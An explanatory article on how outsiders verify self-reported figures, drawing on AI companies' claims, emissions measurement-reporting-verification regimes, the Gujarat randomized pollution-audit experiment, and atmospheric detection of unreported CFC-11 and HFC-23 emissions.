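# Verifying what AI providers report about their own safety and use

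## What AI providers report about themselves and how reports are checked

Companies that build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) publish claims about which model answers a request, how it scored in tests, how dangerous it might be, how often it has gone wrong and how many people use it. Most of these claims are self-reports, meaning that the company collected or controlled the data behind them. Outsiders usually cannot see that data, and the company has the strongest interest in a good result.

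When developers send questions to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, through its programming interface, each answer comes with the name of the model that OpenAI says wrote it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Its competitor Anthropic concluded in 2025 that the risk of its Claude models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, publishes counts of its cars' crashes. In October 2025 OpenAI said that 800 million people use ChatGPT each week.

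Self-reporting is much older than AI. Factories report their own pollution and countries their own emissions, largely because it would cost authorities too much to collect the information themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, shows formally that when a party reports its own harmful act, the authority saves the expense of finding it and the party faces a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. The saving is only worthwhile if the reports are true, so these older fields have also had to develop ways to check them.

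### Measurement, reporting and verification

When a party measures and reports its own conduct and someone else checks the report, the arrangement is usually called MRV, for measurement (or monitoring), reporting and verification. The European Union's emissions trading system repeats this cycle every year. Factories, power stations and airlines in the scheme must hand in allowances to match the greenhouse gases they emit, so an operator saves money on each tonne it leaves out of its report.

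The cycle starts with a monitoring plan that defines what counts. The operator writes the plan before the year begins and a public authority has to approve it, which makes it harder to pick a convenient method once the results are in. The operator then measures its emissions through the year and reports them. The European Commission's (2022) guide for plant operators gives the aim as "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported". A verifier (any person or body other than the reporter that checks a self-report) checks the annual report before the operator submits it by 31 March, and a national accreditation body vouches for the verifier. By 30 September the operator surrenders its allowances. If it has too few, it pays €100 for each missing tonne, a sum that rises with inflation, and its name is made public, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

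The term MRV (measurement, reporting and verification) comes from climate diplomacy. The 1992 United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) obliged member countries to report their emissions. Until 2007, officials only compiled and summarised the reports from developing countries, according to the UNFCCC's *Handbook on Measurement, Reporting and Verification for Developing Country Parties* (2014). That year, at a conference in Bali, governments agreed that efforts to cut emissions should be "measurable, reportable and verifiable". *Measurement, Reporting and Verification in a Post-2012 Climate Agreement* (Breidenich and Bodansky, 2009) points to an earlier example of strict verification in arms control, where each side monitored the other with satellites, radar and seismic sensors and sent inspectors to sites.

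Gillenwater (2014), in *Reflections on MRV in an Era of Climate Policy Sluggishness*, says two embarrassments brought the measurement, reporting and verification (MRV) of emissions to public attention. Between 2005 and 2007, the EU handed out too many emissions allowances based on careless data, and their price collapsed. Investors and policy makers also came to doubt the credits that projects in developing countries earned under the Clean Development Mechanism, a Kyoto Protocol scheme.

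Breidenich and Bodansky distinguish between measuring, reporting and verifying. Measuring means describing something in reasonably precise and objective terms, not necessarily with a number. For example, the secretariat of CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, grades each country's wildlife legislation on a three-point scale. A company's rating of a risk as "low" could also count as a measurement if other people could apply the scale and reach the same rating. Reporting takes little effort, and nearly every environmental treaty requires it. Verifying means independently checking either the information or the procedure that produced it, and most environmental treaties make no provision for that. Even under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, governments' reports are checked only after someone brings a complaint. Some claims cannot be verified at all.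 An outsider can confirm that a country adopted a fuel-efficiency standard and that its cars' emissions fell, but cannot know how much of the fall the standard caused.

A regime can also collect and review reports but do little about the bad ones. The compliance committee of the 2015 Paris Agreement describes itself as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". According to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), 105 countries had met their mandatory reporting duties by July 2026 and 14 had not. The committee's tools for the 14 are letters, reminders, consultations and guidance.

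It also matters who hires the verifier. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, project developers paid the private auditors who checked their projects. In 2009, Breidenich and Bodansky considered the checks fairly rigorous and attributed most complaints about the credits to the difficulty of telling whether a project would have gone ahead anyway. In 2014, Gillenwater argued that incompetence and conflicts of interest had plagued the auditing from the beginning, and that verifiers should work for the regulator. He also thinks a regime should sometimes accept a scientifically cruder figure if outsiders can check it more easily. This sacrifices some accuracy, but is probably worthwhile where the reporter has a motive to cheat.

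### How a self-report goes wrong

Self-reporting bias is a systematic gap, in the reporting party's favor, between what it reports and what is true. The gap counts as bias whether or not anyone lied. For example, a hypothetical chatbot company publishes a yearly count of harmful incidents. The true number is 100, but the company would like to report 30, and it has several ways to do so.

An AI company could publish a false incident count. It could publish the count for the product with the best record and omit the others, which is selective disclosure. Or it could choose a convenient reporting boundary, the rule that decides what a report counts. For example, it could count incidents in its own app but exclude those in products that other firms build on the same model.

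The choice of measurement method also gives a provider room to influence the result. If an automatic grader scores conversations from 0 to 10 for harm, someone must decide whether "harmful" begins at 5 or at 8. Choices like this are often legitimate. The UN climate rules let countries choose simpler or more elaborate methods of estimating emissions, depending on the data they have. But two defensible methods can give different totals, so a reporter can choose the one that gives the total it prefers.

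The company may also report 30 incidents because its monitoring found only 30 of the 100 that occurred. Its detection rate, the share of real incidents that its monitoring finds, is then 30 percent. If the company improves its monitoring and finds 60 of 100 incidents next year, its published count doubles even though no more incidents occurred. A competitor that does no monitoring can report zero.

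Finally, a report may describe a correct number misleadingly. "No evidence of serious harm" is true if nobody has looked for any. Wording can also overstate the results, as when a company calls a product safe after a handful of tests, or understate them, as when it describes a clear failure as an area for improvement.

Only the false number requires someone to lie; in all the other cases, every statement in the report can be accurate and every employee sincere. Readers can therefore infer less from a company's reputation for honesty than they might hope.

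Not every wrong report is biased. A reporter at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, looked into alarming figures for cancer-causing air pollution in Portland that turned out to be untrue. The figures came from industry's own reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), yet the error made the polluter look worse, which was not in its interest. A checker who treats every discrepancy as evidence of cheating will sometimes accuse companies that were only careless.

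### How outsiders find bias

The easiest place to start is the reports themselves. Honest readings of a pollutant should fall on both sides of a legal limit, so a cluster just under it is suspicious. Economists found such a cluster in auditors' reports on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Another test looks at first digits. In many large collections of measurements, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law, and people who make up figures tend not to reproduce it. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the law to American plants' reports of lead before and after the EPA changed its rules in 2001, and concluded that the reports had become more accurate. Such tests can detect only distorted numbers, so they would miss a provider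 that reports accurate numbers but defines too narrowly what it counts.

Independent measurement is a stronger check because the reporting party does not take part in it. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the air emissions that plants declared in the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's public register of toxic releases, with readings from the EPA's own monitors. The plants reported large reductions, but the monitors did not always show a similar drop in the air. A monitor detects pollution from any source, so a mismatch casts doubt on the inventory but does not show that a particular plant misreported. Scientists can similarly check national greenhouse-gas reports by measuring the gases in the atmosphere.

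Verifiers need checking as well. In a backcheck, a second team remeasures some of a verifier's cases, ideally soon after the first measurement and without telling the verifier beforehand which cases it will pick. If the verifier's figures are consistently lower than the second team's, the verifier or whoever pays it is probably at fault.

Reviewers can also check a report against records that others keep for their own purposes. Breidenich and Bodansky describe how reviewers of developed countries' greenhouse-gas inventories compare the energy statistics with those of the International Energy Agency and the farming statistics with those of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Under CITES, one country's record of an export should match another's record of an import. Cloud providers, which rent computers to AI companies, keep comparable records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist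 and colleagues, 2024) proposed that these providers help verify what AI developers report, since developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. A provider can use billing and usage data to work out how much computing a customer used, and probably whether the customer was training a large model. It cannot tell what data went into the training, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Some AI developers also run their own data centres, so no outside provider has records of the computing done there.

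The remaining source is insiders. An employee may know about a test that the company ran and left out, or a meeting at which somebody moved the boundary, and no instrument will detect either. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) consider rewarding people who are close to an offender for information. They warn that a reward open to everyone can attract wasted effort, and that preventing reprisals may require force, which the state is reluctant to leave in private hands.

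### When misreporting pays

Whether a company shades its figures depends partly on what it stands to lose. The economic model of this goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave it a mathematical form, on the assumption that people commit an offence when they expect to do better by it than by spending their time and money on something else. In Polinsky and Shavell's notation an offender goes ahead if g > pf, that is, if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. For self-reports it helps to split the probability in two, because an inspector can turn up and notice nothing. Misreporting then pays unless

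p × d × F > g

where p is the chance that someone checks the report, d the chance that the check detects the fault, F the penalty and g the gain.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a company gains $2 million from a flattering figure, one report in five is checked (p = 0.2), and a check finds the fault half the time (d = 0.5). The chance of getting caught is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the penalty has to exceed $2 million ÷ 0.1, or $20 million, to deter cheating. If d rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to $12.5 million. If d is zero because the verifier prefers not to look, no penalty is large enough. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) has a variant in which a company that gets caught also forfeits the gain. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the reports, the condition becomes p × d × (F + g) ≥ g, where F is the penalty and g is the gain, and the required penalty drops to $18 million.

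Repeated audits raise the chance of catching a fault. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit and about 0.69 over three annual audits. This calculation assumes the audits are independent, so repeating them helps much less if the auditor misses the same kinds of fault every year.

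Inspecting rarely and fining heavily gives poor protection against most faults in self-reports. Governments are tempted to do it because inspectors cost money and a bigger fine does not, and Polinsky and Shavell show that it is the best policy in the simplest version of the model, with the fine limited only by what the offender owns. But a company can be fined only for breaking a rule, not for setting a reporting boundary that the rules allow or leaving out a test it was free not to mention. In those cases the fine F is zero, so the inequality fails however often anyone checks.

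### What vendors write when disclosure is voluntary

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks companies that sell AI to the public sector to fill in a voluntary FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover how a product works, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. The coalition reviews the answers mainly for completeness and leaves each government to judge their quality.

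*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed sheets. Two researchers scored how much relevant information the vendor gave in each, using a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were most forthcoming about what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 sheets earned the top score on intended use and its limits. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. None of the numbers vendors did give came from a publicly available dataset on which a buyer could repeat the test. One vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", a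 selling point that doesn't show whether the reports are any good.

The interviews help to explain the gaps. Vendors feared that public-records laws would expose their methods to competitors. Some could not have answered because they build on other companies' models and do not know what data those models were trained on. Many saw the sheet as advertising, which is reasonable because the coalition posts completed sheets in a searchable registry. The gaps did not bother every buyer, and one city finance specialist did not care how the software worked as long as it solved the problem.

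The scores measure how much vendors disclosed. Nobody tested whether the answers were true, so the study gives no estimate of how many sheets contain false numbers, and its sample of 39 sheets from one coalition is small. Even if vendors are honest, omissions such as missing accuracy figures make their products hard for buyers to evaluate. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the sheets alone. They suggest that agencies use the sheets to start a conversation with the vendor, and evaluate the system through independent audits, pilot projects and tests.

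## Pollution audits in Gujarat: what changed when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Some of the clearest evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists and the state's pollution regulator ran a randomised experiment on factory audits in 2009 and 2010. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared auditors the factories hired with auditors the researchers assigned and paid. A second team then remeasured pollution at the factories in both groups.

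### Auditors who worked for the plants

Farmers in Gujarat went to court in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's High Court ordered yearly audits of the plants most likely to pollute. This history comes from *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the experiment. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The report goes to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 plants and has too few staff to inspect them all properly.

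Under the court's scheme, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its licence. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work, so a strict auditor could expect to lose clients to a lenient one.

Prices suggest that many auditors were not doing full audits. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a full audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did nothing with them. The court refused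 in 2010 and told the board to start using the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### How the experiment worked

The study covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that had to be audited in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new scheme and left the other 240 under the old one as a control group. The two groups were similar at the start, so any large difference that appeared later was probably due to the new scheme.

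Plants in the new scheme had to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and was fixed at 45,000 rupees, regardless of what the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges also backchecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which readings the colleges would pick. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they had no need to please these plants as clients.

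In the second year the researchers added a reward for accuracy. They scored each auditor on how closely its readings matched the backchecks, then paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the more accurate half, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of control plants. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. About six months after the last audits, a final survey measured pollution at 408 plants in both groups.

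### Readings just under the limit

The problem is clearest in the results for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney gas. The legal limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old scheme, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met it and that 73 percent had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the backchecks, only 19 percent of plants fell in that range and 59 percent were over the limit.

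The backchecks did not show the same cluster, as they would have if plants had cut pollution just enough to pass or if the government had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. They also showed more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to hide violations would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors were probably writing down a safe number without measuring anything.

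Plants knew the date of an audit in advance, and some may have run their filters harder that day. That could explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the unannounced backchecks, but not why the auditors reported so few very low readings.

Across all pollutants, 56 percent of backcheck readings at control plants were within the limits, but auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. Under the new scheme, this gap shrank by 23 points, so false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some distortion remained. For particulates, auditors in the new scheme still placed 39 percent of plants in the band just below the limit, while backchecks found 14 percent there.

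### The same audit firms under both schemes

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so the researchers could test whether the new scheme had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new scheme than at a plant that had hired it directly. Plants in the new scheme were not dirtier on average, so honest auditing in both cases would not have produced this difference.

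The comparison also counts against the idea that auditors cheated because they were short of money. A firm with extra income from the new scheme could have spent it on better measurements everywhere, yet it kept reporting more compliance at the plants that hired it. Finding and expelling a few crooked firms would probably not have solved the problem.

The evidence that auditors changed what they reported is stronger than the evidence that their reports became more accurate. When the researchers compared each firm's readings with backchecks, the improvement within firms was somewhat smaller than the overall improvement, and one that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. This comparison used about 1,100 readings, while the test of what auditors reported used 13,000.

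### What a clean report is worth

A clean report is useful to a regulator or a buyer only if violators seldom get one. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms violate a standard and that any auditor passes 95 percent of compliant firms. Suppose also that a captive auditor, one that depends on the firms for its business, passes 60 percent of violators, while an independent auditor passes 10 percent.

| | Captive auditor | Independent auditor |
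|---|---|---|
| Compliant firms that pass (of 700) | 665 | 665 |
| Violators that pass (of 300) | 180 | 30 |
| All firms that pass | 845 | 695 |
| Share of passed firms that are violators | 21% | 4% |

Before any audit, a firm has a 30 percent chance of being a violator. A pass from the captive auditor lowers that chance only to 21 percent, so it is weak evidence of compliance. A pass from the independent auditor lowers it to about 4 percent. The captive auditor is more believable when it fails a firm. It fails 120 violators and 35 compliant firms, so 77 percent of the firms it fails are violators.

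The Gujarat figures allow a similar calculation if the backchecks are treated as correct. Under the old scheme, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as compliant when only 56 percent were, so at least a third of the compliant readings were false. For particulates, at least 56 percent were false. Under the new scheme, the minimum share of false compliant readings for all pollutants combined fell to about 8 percent.

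A reader cannot do this calculation from a single audit report, because it depends on how often the auditor passes violators. Estimating that rate requires backchecks or other evidence of what the auditor missed.

### Whether the factories polluted less

Each pollutant has its own scale, so the researchers expressed pollution in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. In the final survey, average pollution was 0.211 standard deviations lower at plants in the new scheme. Auditors also reported pollution more accurately under the new scheme. The gap between their readings and backchecks had been 0.304 standard deviations under the old scheme, and it was 0.210 standard deviations smaller under the new one.

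Some pollutants fell substantially. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, has a limit of 30 milligrams per litre. Its standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, so 0.211 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' research network, J-PAL, puts the overall fall at 28 percent, but the 2013 working paper gives no such percentage.

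The evidence that plants cut emissions is weaker than the evidence that auditors reported more honestly. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the effect, which drops to 0.143 or 0.114 standard deviations if those readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because the same plants had long records of heavy pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

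The improvement seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, possibly because the board was much more likely to punish extreme violations. When its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power less than 10 percent of the time. When the reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70 percent of the time. Honest audits therefore gave a plant just over the limit little reason to clean up.

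A parallel trial tested whether the board could get the same result by inspecting plants more often. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report to 3ie by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes how retired board staff helped to double inspections at randomly chosen plants from two to four a year. The board cited more violations at those plants, but pollution did not fall significantly in a preliminary analysis.

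### Which part of the package mattered

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have required far more plants than the two regions had.

The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the scheme, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Auditors in the new scheme reported higher pollution from the start, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. Their readings then fell gradually through the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up, and jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Readings in the control group did not jump. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, and they introduced it by showing each auditor how its first-year readings scored against the backchecks. Seeing the score may have made some auditors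 more careful even without the money.

The evidence on backchecks is more tentative. When the colleges began remeasuring control plants, auditors whose client had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at other control plants. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the risk of a backcheck may improve accuracy somewhat without the other changes.

Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little. Auditors in the new scheme received about 21,000 rupees more per audit than control plants paid them, but an auditor who had been skipping measurements had to spend about 26,000 more to take them all. Without backchecks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

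The argument for random assignment and central payment is only theoretical, though it is a good one. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency wins business, and the risk of an occasional backcheck may not outweigh that gain. If a regulator assigns auditors but lets the fee fall below the cost of measuring, the auditors cannot afford to do the work. Duflo and colleagues therefore regard the parts of the reform as complements.

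The 80 percent fall in false reports was measured at the end of the second year, when all four parts were in force. A regulator that adopts only some of them has no experimental evidence of how well its version works.

### The reform of 2015 and India's national rules

Gujarat adopted only some of the reforms. The board's leaders approved a new audit scheme in 2012, but a court order required the audits, and the High Court did not agree to the change until January 2015. Since March 2015, software has assigned auditors to plants at random. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. The researchers had recommended random assignment, a set fee and backchecks, but not the accuracy bonus.

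As of 2019, Gujarat's pollution board had not adopted backchecks, the independent measurements that had exposed the auditors' false readings. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* had said that the new guidelines required someone to double-check the auditors' work, but 3ie found that board officials were still reading through the audit reports themselves and nobody was returning to the plants to remeasure. A former official said that the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. No official gave a reason, though 3ie suggests that money, staff or the influence of existing auditors may have played a part.

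India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later found other faults in the scheme. CAG's *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022) noted that the audit reports did not assess how much pollution a given industry could cause, although doing so was one of the scheme's original purposes, and that the public could not see the information.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh both studied Gujarat's scheme. A circular from the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) went further than Gujarat on payment. Plants would pay a set fee to the board, which would then pay an auditor it chose at random. But according to 3ie, neither state had changed its system by 2019, and both still relied on plants to certify their own compliance.

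India's national Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (August 2025), require random assignment of auditors and forbid them to audit a business in which they have a financial interest. But the rules' list of auditors' tasks includes audits assigned by a project's own developer, and it is unclear how the two provisions fit together. The rules leave the size of auditors' fees and how they are paid to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that payment can create. A new agency is to monitor auditors' performance, but the clause assigning this task does not mention backchecks.

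### Auditors in other industries

Companies in most fields, including finance, food safety and carbon offsets, hire their own auditors, and an AI company that commissions an audit of itself does the same. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market that worked differently and no reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

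The studies they cite from other industries mostly agree with the Gujarat results, though these studies are older and none is a randomised trial of auditor independence. Two concern credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay and are usually paid by the borrower. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

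Di Tella and Schargrodsky studied hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires and found that higher wages reduced corruption among purchasing staff only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This fits the view that better pay for Gujarat's auditors would have done little without backchecks.

Reputation can, however, give auditors a reason to report accurately. A companion study by the same economists found some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. This effect should be stronger in a market with a few large audit firms, since each has more to lose from a scandal, but Duflo and colleagues note that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it.

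J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets. It is more plausible that the direction of the effect would carry over than its size. A second team can remeasure a pollutant within days and compare it with a legal limit, whereas a financial auditor may need months to learn a client's books. For such work, the economists suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year.

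## Greenhouse-gas reports checked by verifiers and by measuring the air

In Gujarat a second team had to visit each factory with instruments to test the auditors' readings. Scientists can check reports of some greenhouse gases from hundreds of kilometres away, because the gases a factory releases enter the air whether or not it reports them. They have found large errors in the official figures for CFC-11, HFC-23 and methane. Governments and carbon markets also rely on verifiers who go through a company's records, and how well this works depends on what the verifier has to confirm.

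### Counting from records and counting from the air

An emissions inventory is a table of estimated emissions, and most entries come from a multiplication. The compiler takes an amount of activity, such as tonnes of coal burned or the number of gas wells in a region, and multiplies it by an emission factor, the average release per unit of activity. If a plant destroys part of the gas before it escapes, the compiler takes that off:

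emissions = activity × emission factor × (1 − share destroyed)

Factories make HFC-23 as a by-product when they produce HCFC-22, a refrigerant and an ingredient of non-stick plastics. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate about 14,700 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. China produced 645,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2017, according to *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020). At a typical rate of 2.4 percent, its factories would have made about 15,500 tonnes of HFC-23. China reported destroying 98 percent of it, which would leave about 300 tonnes.

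That result depends heavily on the share destroyed. If the factories had destroyed 90 percent, they would have released 1,550 tonnes, five times as much. The factories themselves keep the records that would show what share they destroyed.

Scientists can also estimate emissions from measurements of the air. HFC-23 lasts for more than two centuries, so most of what factories have released is still in the atmosphere. In 2023 its average concentration rose by 0.97 parts per trillion to 36.8, according to *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the rise alone required about 12,000 tonnes of emissions. New emissions also had to replace the roughly 1/228 of the existing stock, or 2,000 tonnes, that natural processes removed,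 which brings the total to about 14,000 tonnes. The panel estimates 14,200 tonnes, give or take 700, using a model that divides the atmosphere into twelve boxes. Estimates based on countries' reports are 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes lower than the panel's.

This sum gives a world total but doesn't show where the gas came from. To find a source, scientists need a station downwind of it and a record of the winds. In *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a station at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, which samples the air every two hours. For each sample, they used a computer model to trace 50,000 virtual particles backwards from the station through 20 days of weather and work out where the air had been. If the readings jump whenever the air has crossed a particular province, the source is probably there.

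A calculation called an inversion then looks for the map of emissions that best explains all the readings together. It minimises

J(p) = ½ (p − p₀)ᵀ B⁻¹ (p − p₀) + ½ (Hp − y)ᵀ R⁻¹ (Hp − y)

Here p is the list of emissions from each square of the map, p₀ is a starting guess, y is the set of measured rises above clean background air, and H converts emissions into the readings they should produce, given the winds. B and R express how uncertain the guess and the measurements are. A map scores badly if it differs greatly from the starting guess or if its predicted readings differ from those the station recorded.

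The reporting country or company does not take part in the sampling, but the estimate is less independent if the scientists take their starting guess from the reporter's own inventory, because the guess largely determines the result wherever the station's measurements provide little information. Park and colleagues used an older scientific estimate of 3,200 tonnes a year for eastern China as their starting guess for every year, so any trend had to come from the measurements. The result also depends on the weather model, which may get the wind wrong, and on what the scientists count as clean background air. A station provides almost no information about regions whose air seldom reaches it.

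### CFC-11: production that nobody reported

CFC-11 destroys ozone, and manufacturers once used it to blow insulating foam. Countries reported that by 2010 they had stopped making it for such uses, so the only emissions expected after that were slow leaks from old foam and refrigerators. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues noticed that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that emissions had been rising since about 2012.

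One innocent explanation was that the old foam was leaking faster than assumed. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* modelled those leaks and their uncertainties and could not reproduce the increase after 2012 without adding new production.

Measurements at stations outside Asia were consistent with declining emissions nearby. But at Gosan and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, the spikes in CFC-11 grew after 2012, as Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* (2019) describes. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced the plumes back with four models and found that eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern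 China*, the researchers' own account, places most of the increase in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China's increase made up 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide rise, and nobody has located the source of the rest.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also found CFC-11 in every foam sample it tested from three Chinese companies in 2018, according to Caixin Global's *China continues to dispute mounting CFC pollution evidence* (2019). Scientists found raised emissions of CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride from eastern China. Both can escape when a factory makes CFC-11, so the region may have produced CFC-11 as well as used it, according to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*.

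China disputed the findings, but its authorities found and closed some illegal production sites. By 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level, both worldwide and in eastern China. That was quick for an environmental treaty, probably partly because the rule was simple. It allowed almost no new production, so nobody could defend the increase as a difference in how emissions were calculated.

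Illegal producers had good reason to hide from their own government, and a government that collects figures only from registered factories will report zero in good faith.

### HFC-23: reported emissions fell while measured emissions rose

The factories producing HFC-23 were known and registered, and the dispute is about how much of the gas they destroyed. China reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45 percent in 2015, 93 percent in 2016 and 98 percent in 2017. India ordered its producers to burn all their HFC-23 from October 2016. If both countries had done what they reported, world emissions of the gas should have fallen by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes.

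Stanley and colleagues checked this against measurements from five remote stations, from Ireland to Tasmania, and found that emissions had instead reached a record of 15,900 tonnes in 2018. If China's cuts were real, emissions from developed countries would have had to rise by 780 percent in two years, or India's by 690 percent, to explain the figures. They thought it more likely that the cuts had partly failed, or that somebody was making HCFC-22 without reporting it. The excess over three years had about the same effect on the climate as all of Spain's greenhouse-gas emissions in 2017.

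Park and colleagues then used the Gosan readings to look for the source. They estimated that eastern China released 5,000 tonnes in 2008 and 9,500 in 2019, although China's reports implied only about 300 for the whole country in 2018. The region accounted for about 47 percent of the worldwide mismatch over 2015–2019. They judged from the production figures that the gas more likely came from the known factories than from hidden ones. A team with many of the same members later changed the inversion method, which lowered the 2019 estimate to about 8,000 tonnes. That revision gives a fair idea of how uncertain these estimates are, but it is small compared with the gap between the estimates and China's reports.

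Emissions have fallen since, though not to the reported level. In *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) estimated that global emissions in 2021 were more than five times what countries had reported. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol has required its members to destroy HFC-23 from these factories "to the extent practicable". Eastern China released about 5,600 tonnes in 2023, according to Montzka and colleagues, while China reported 900 tonnes for the entire country.

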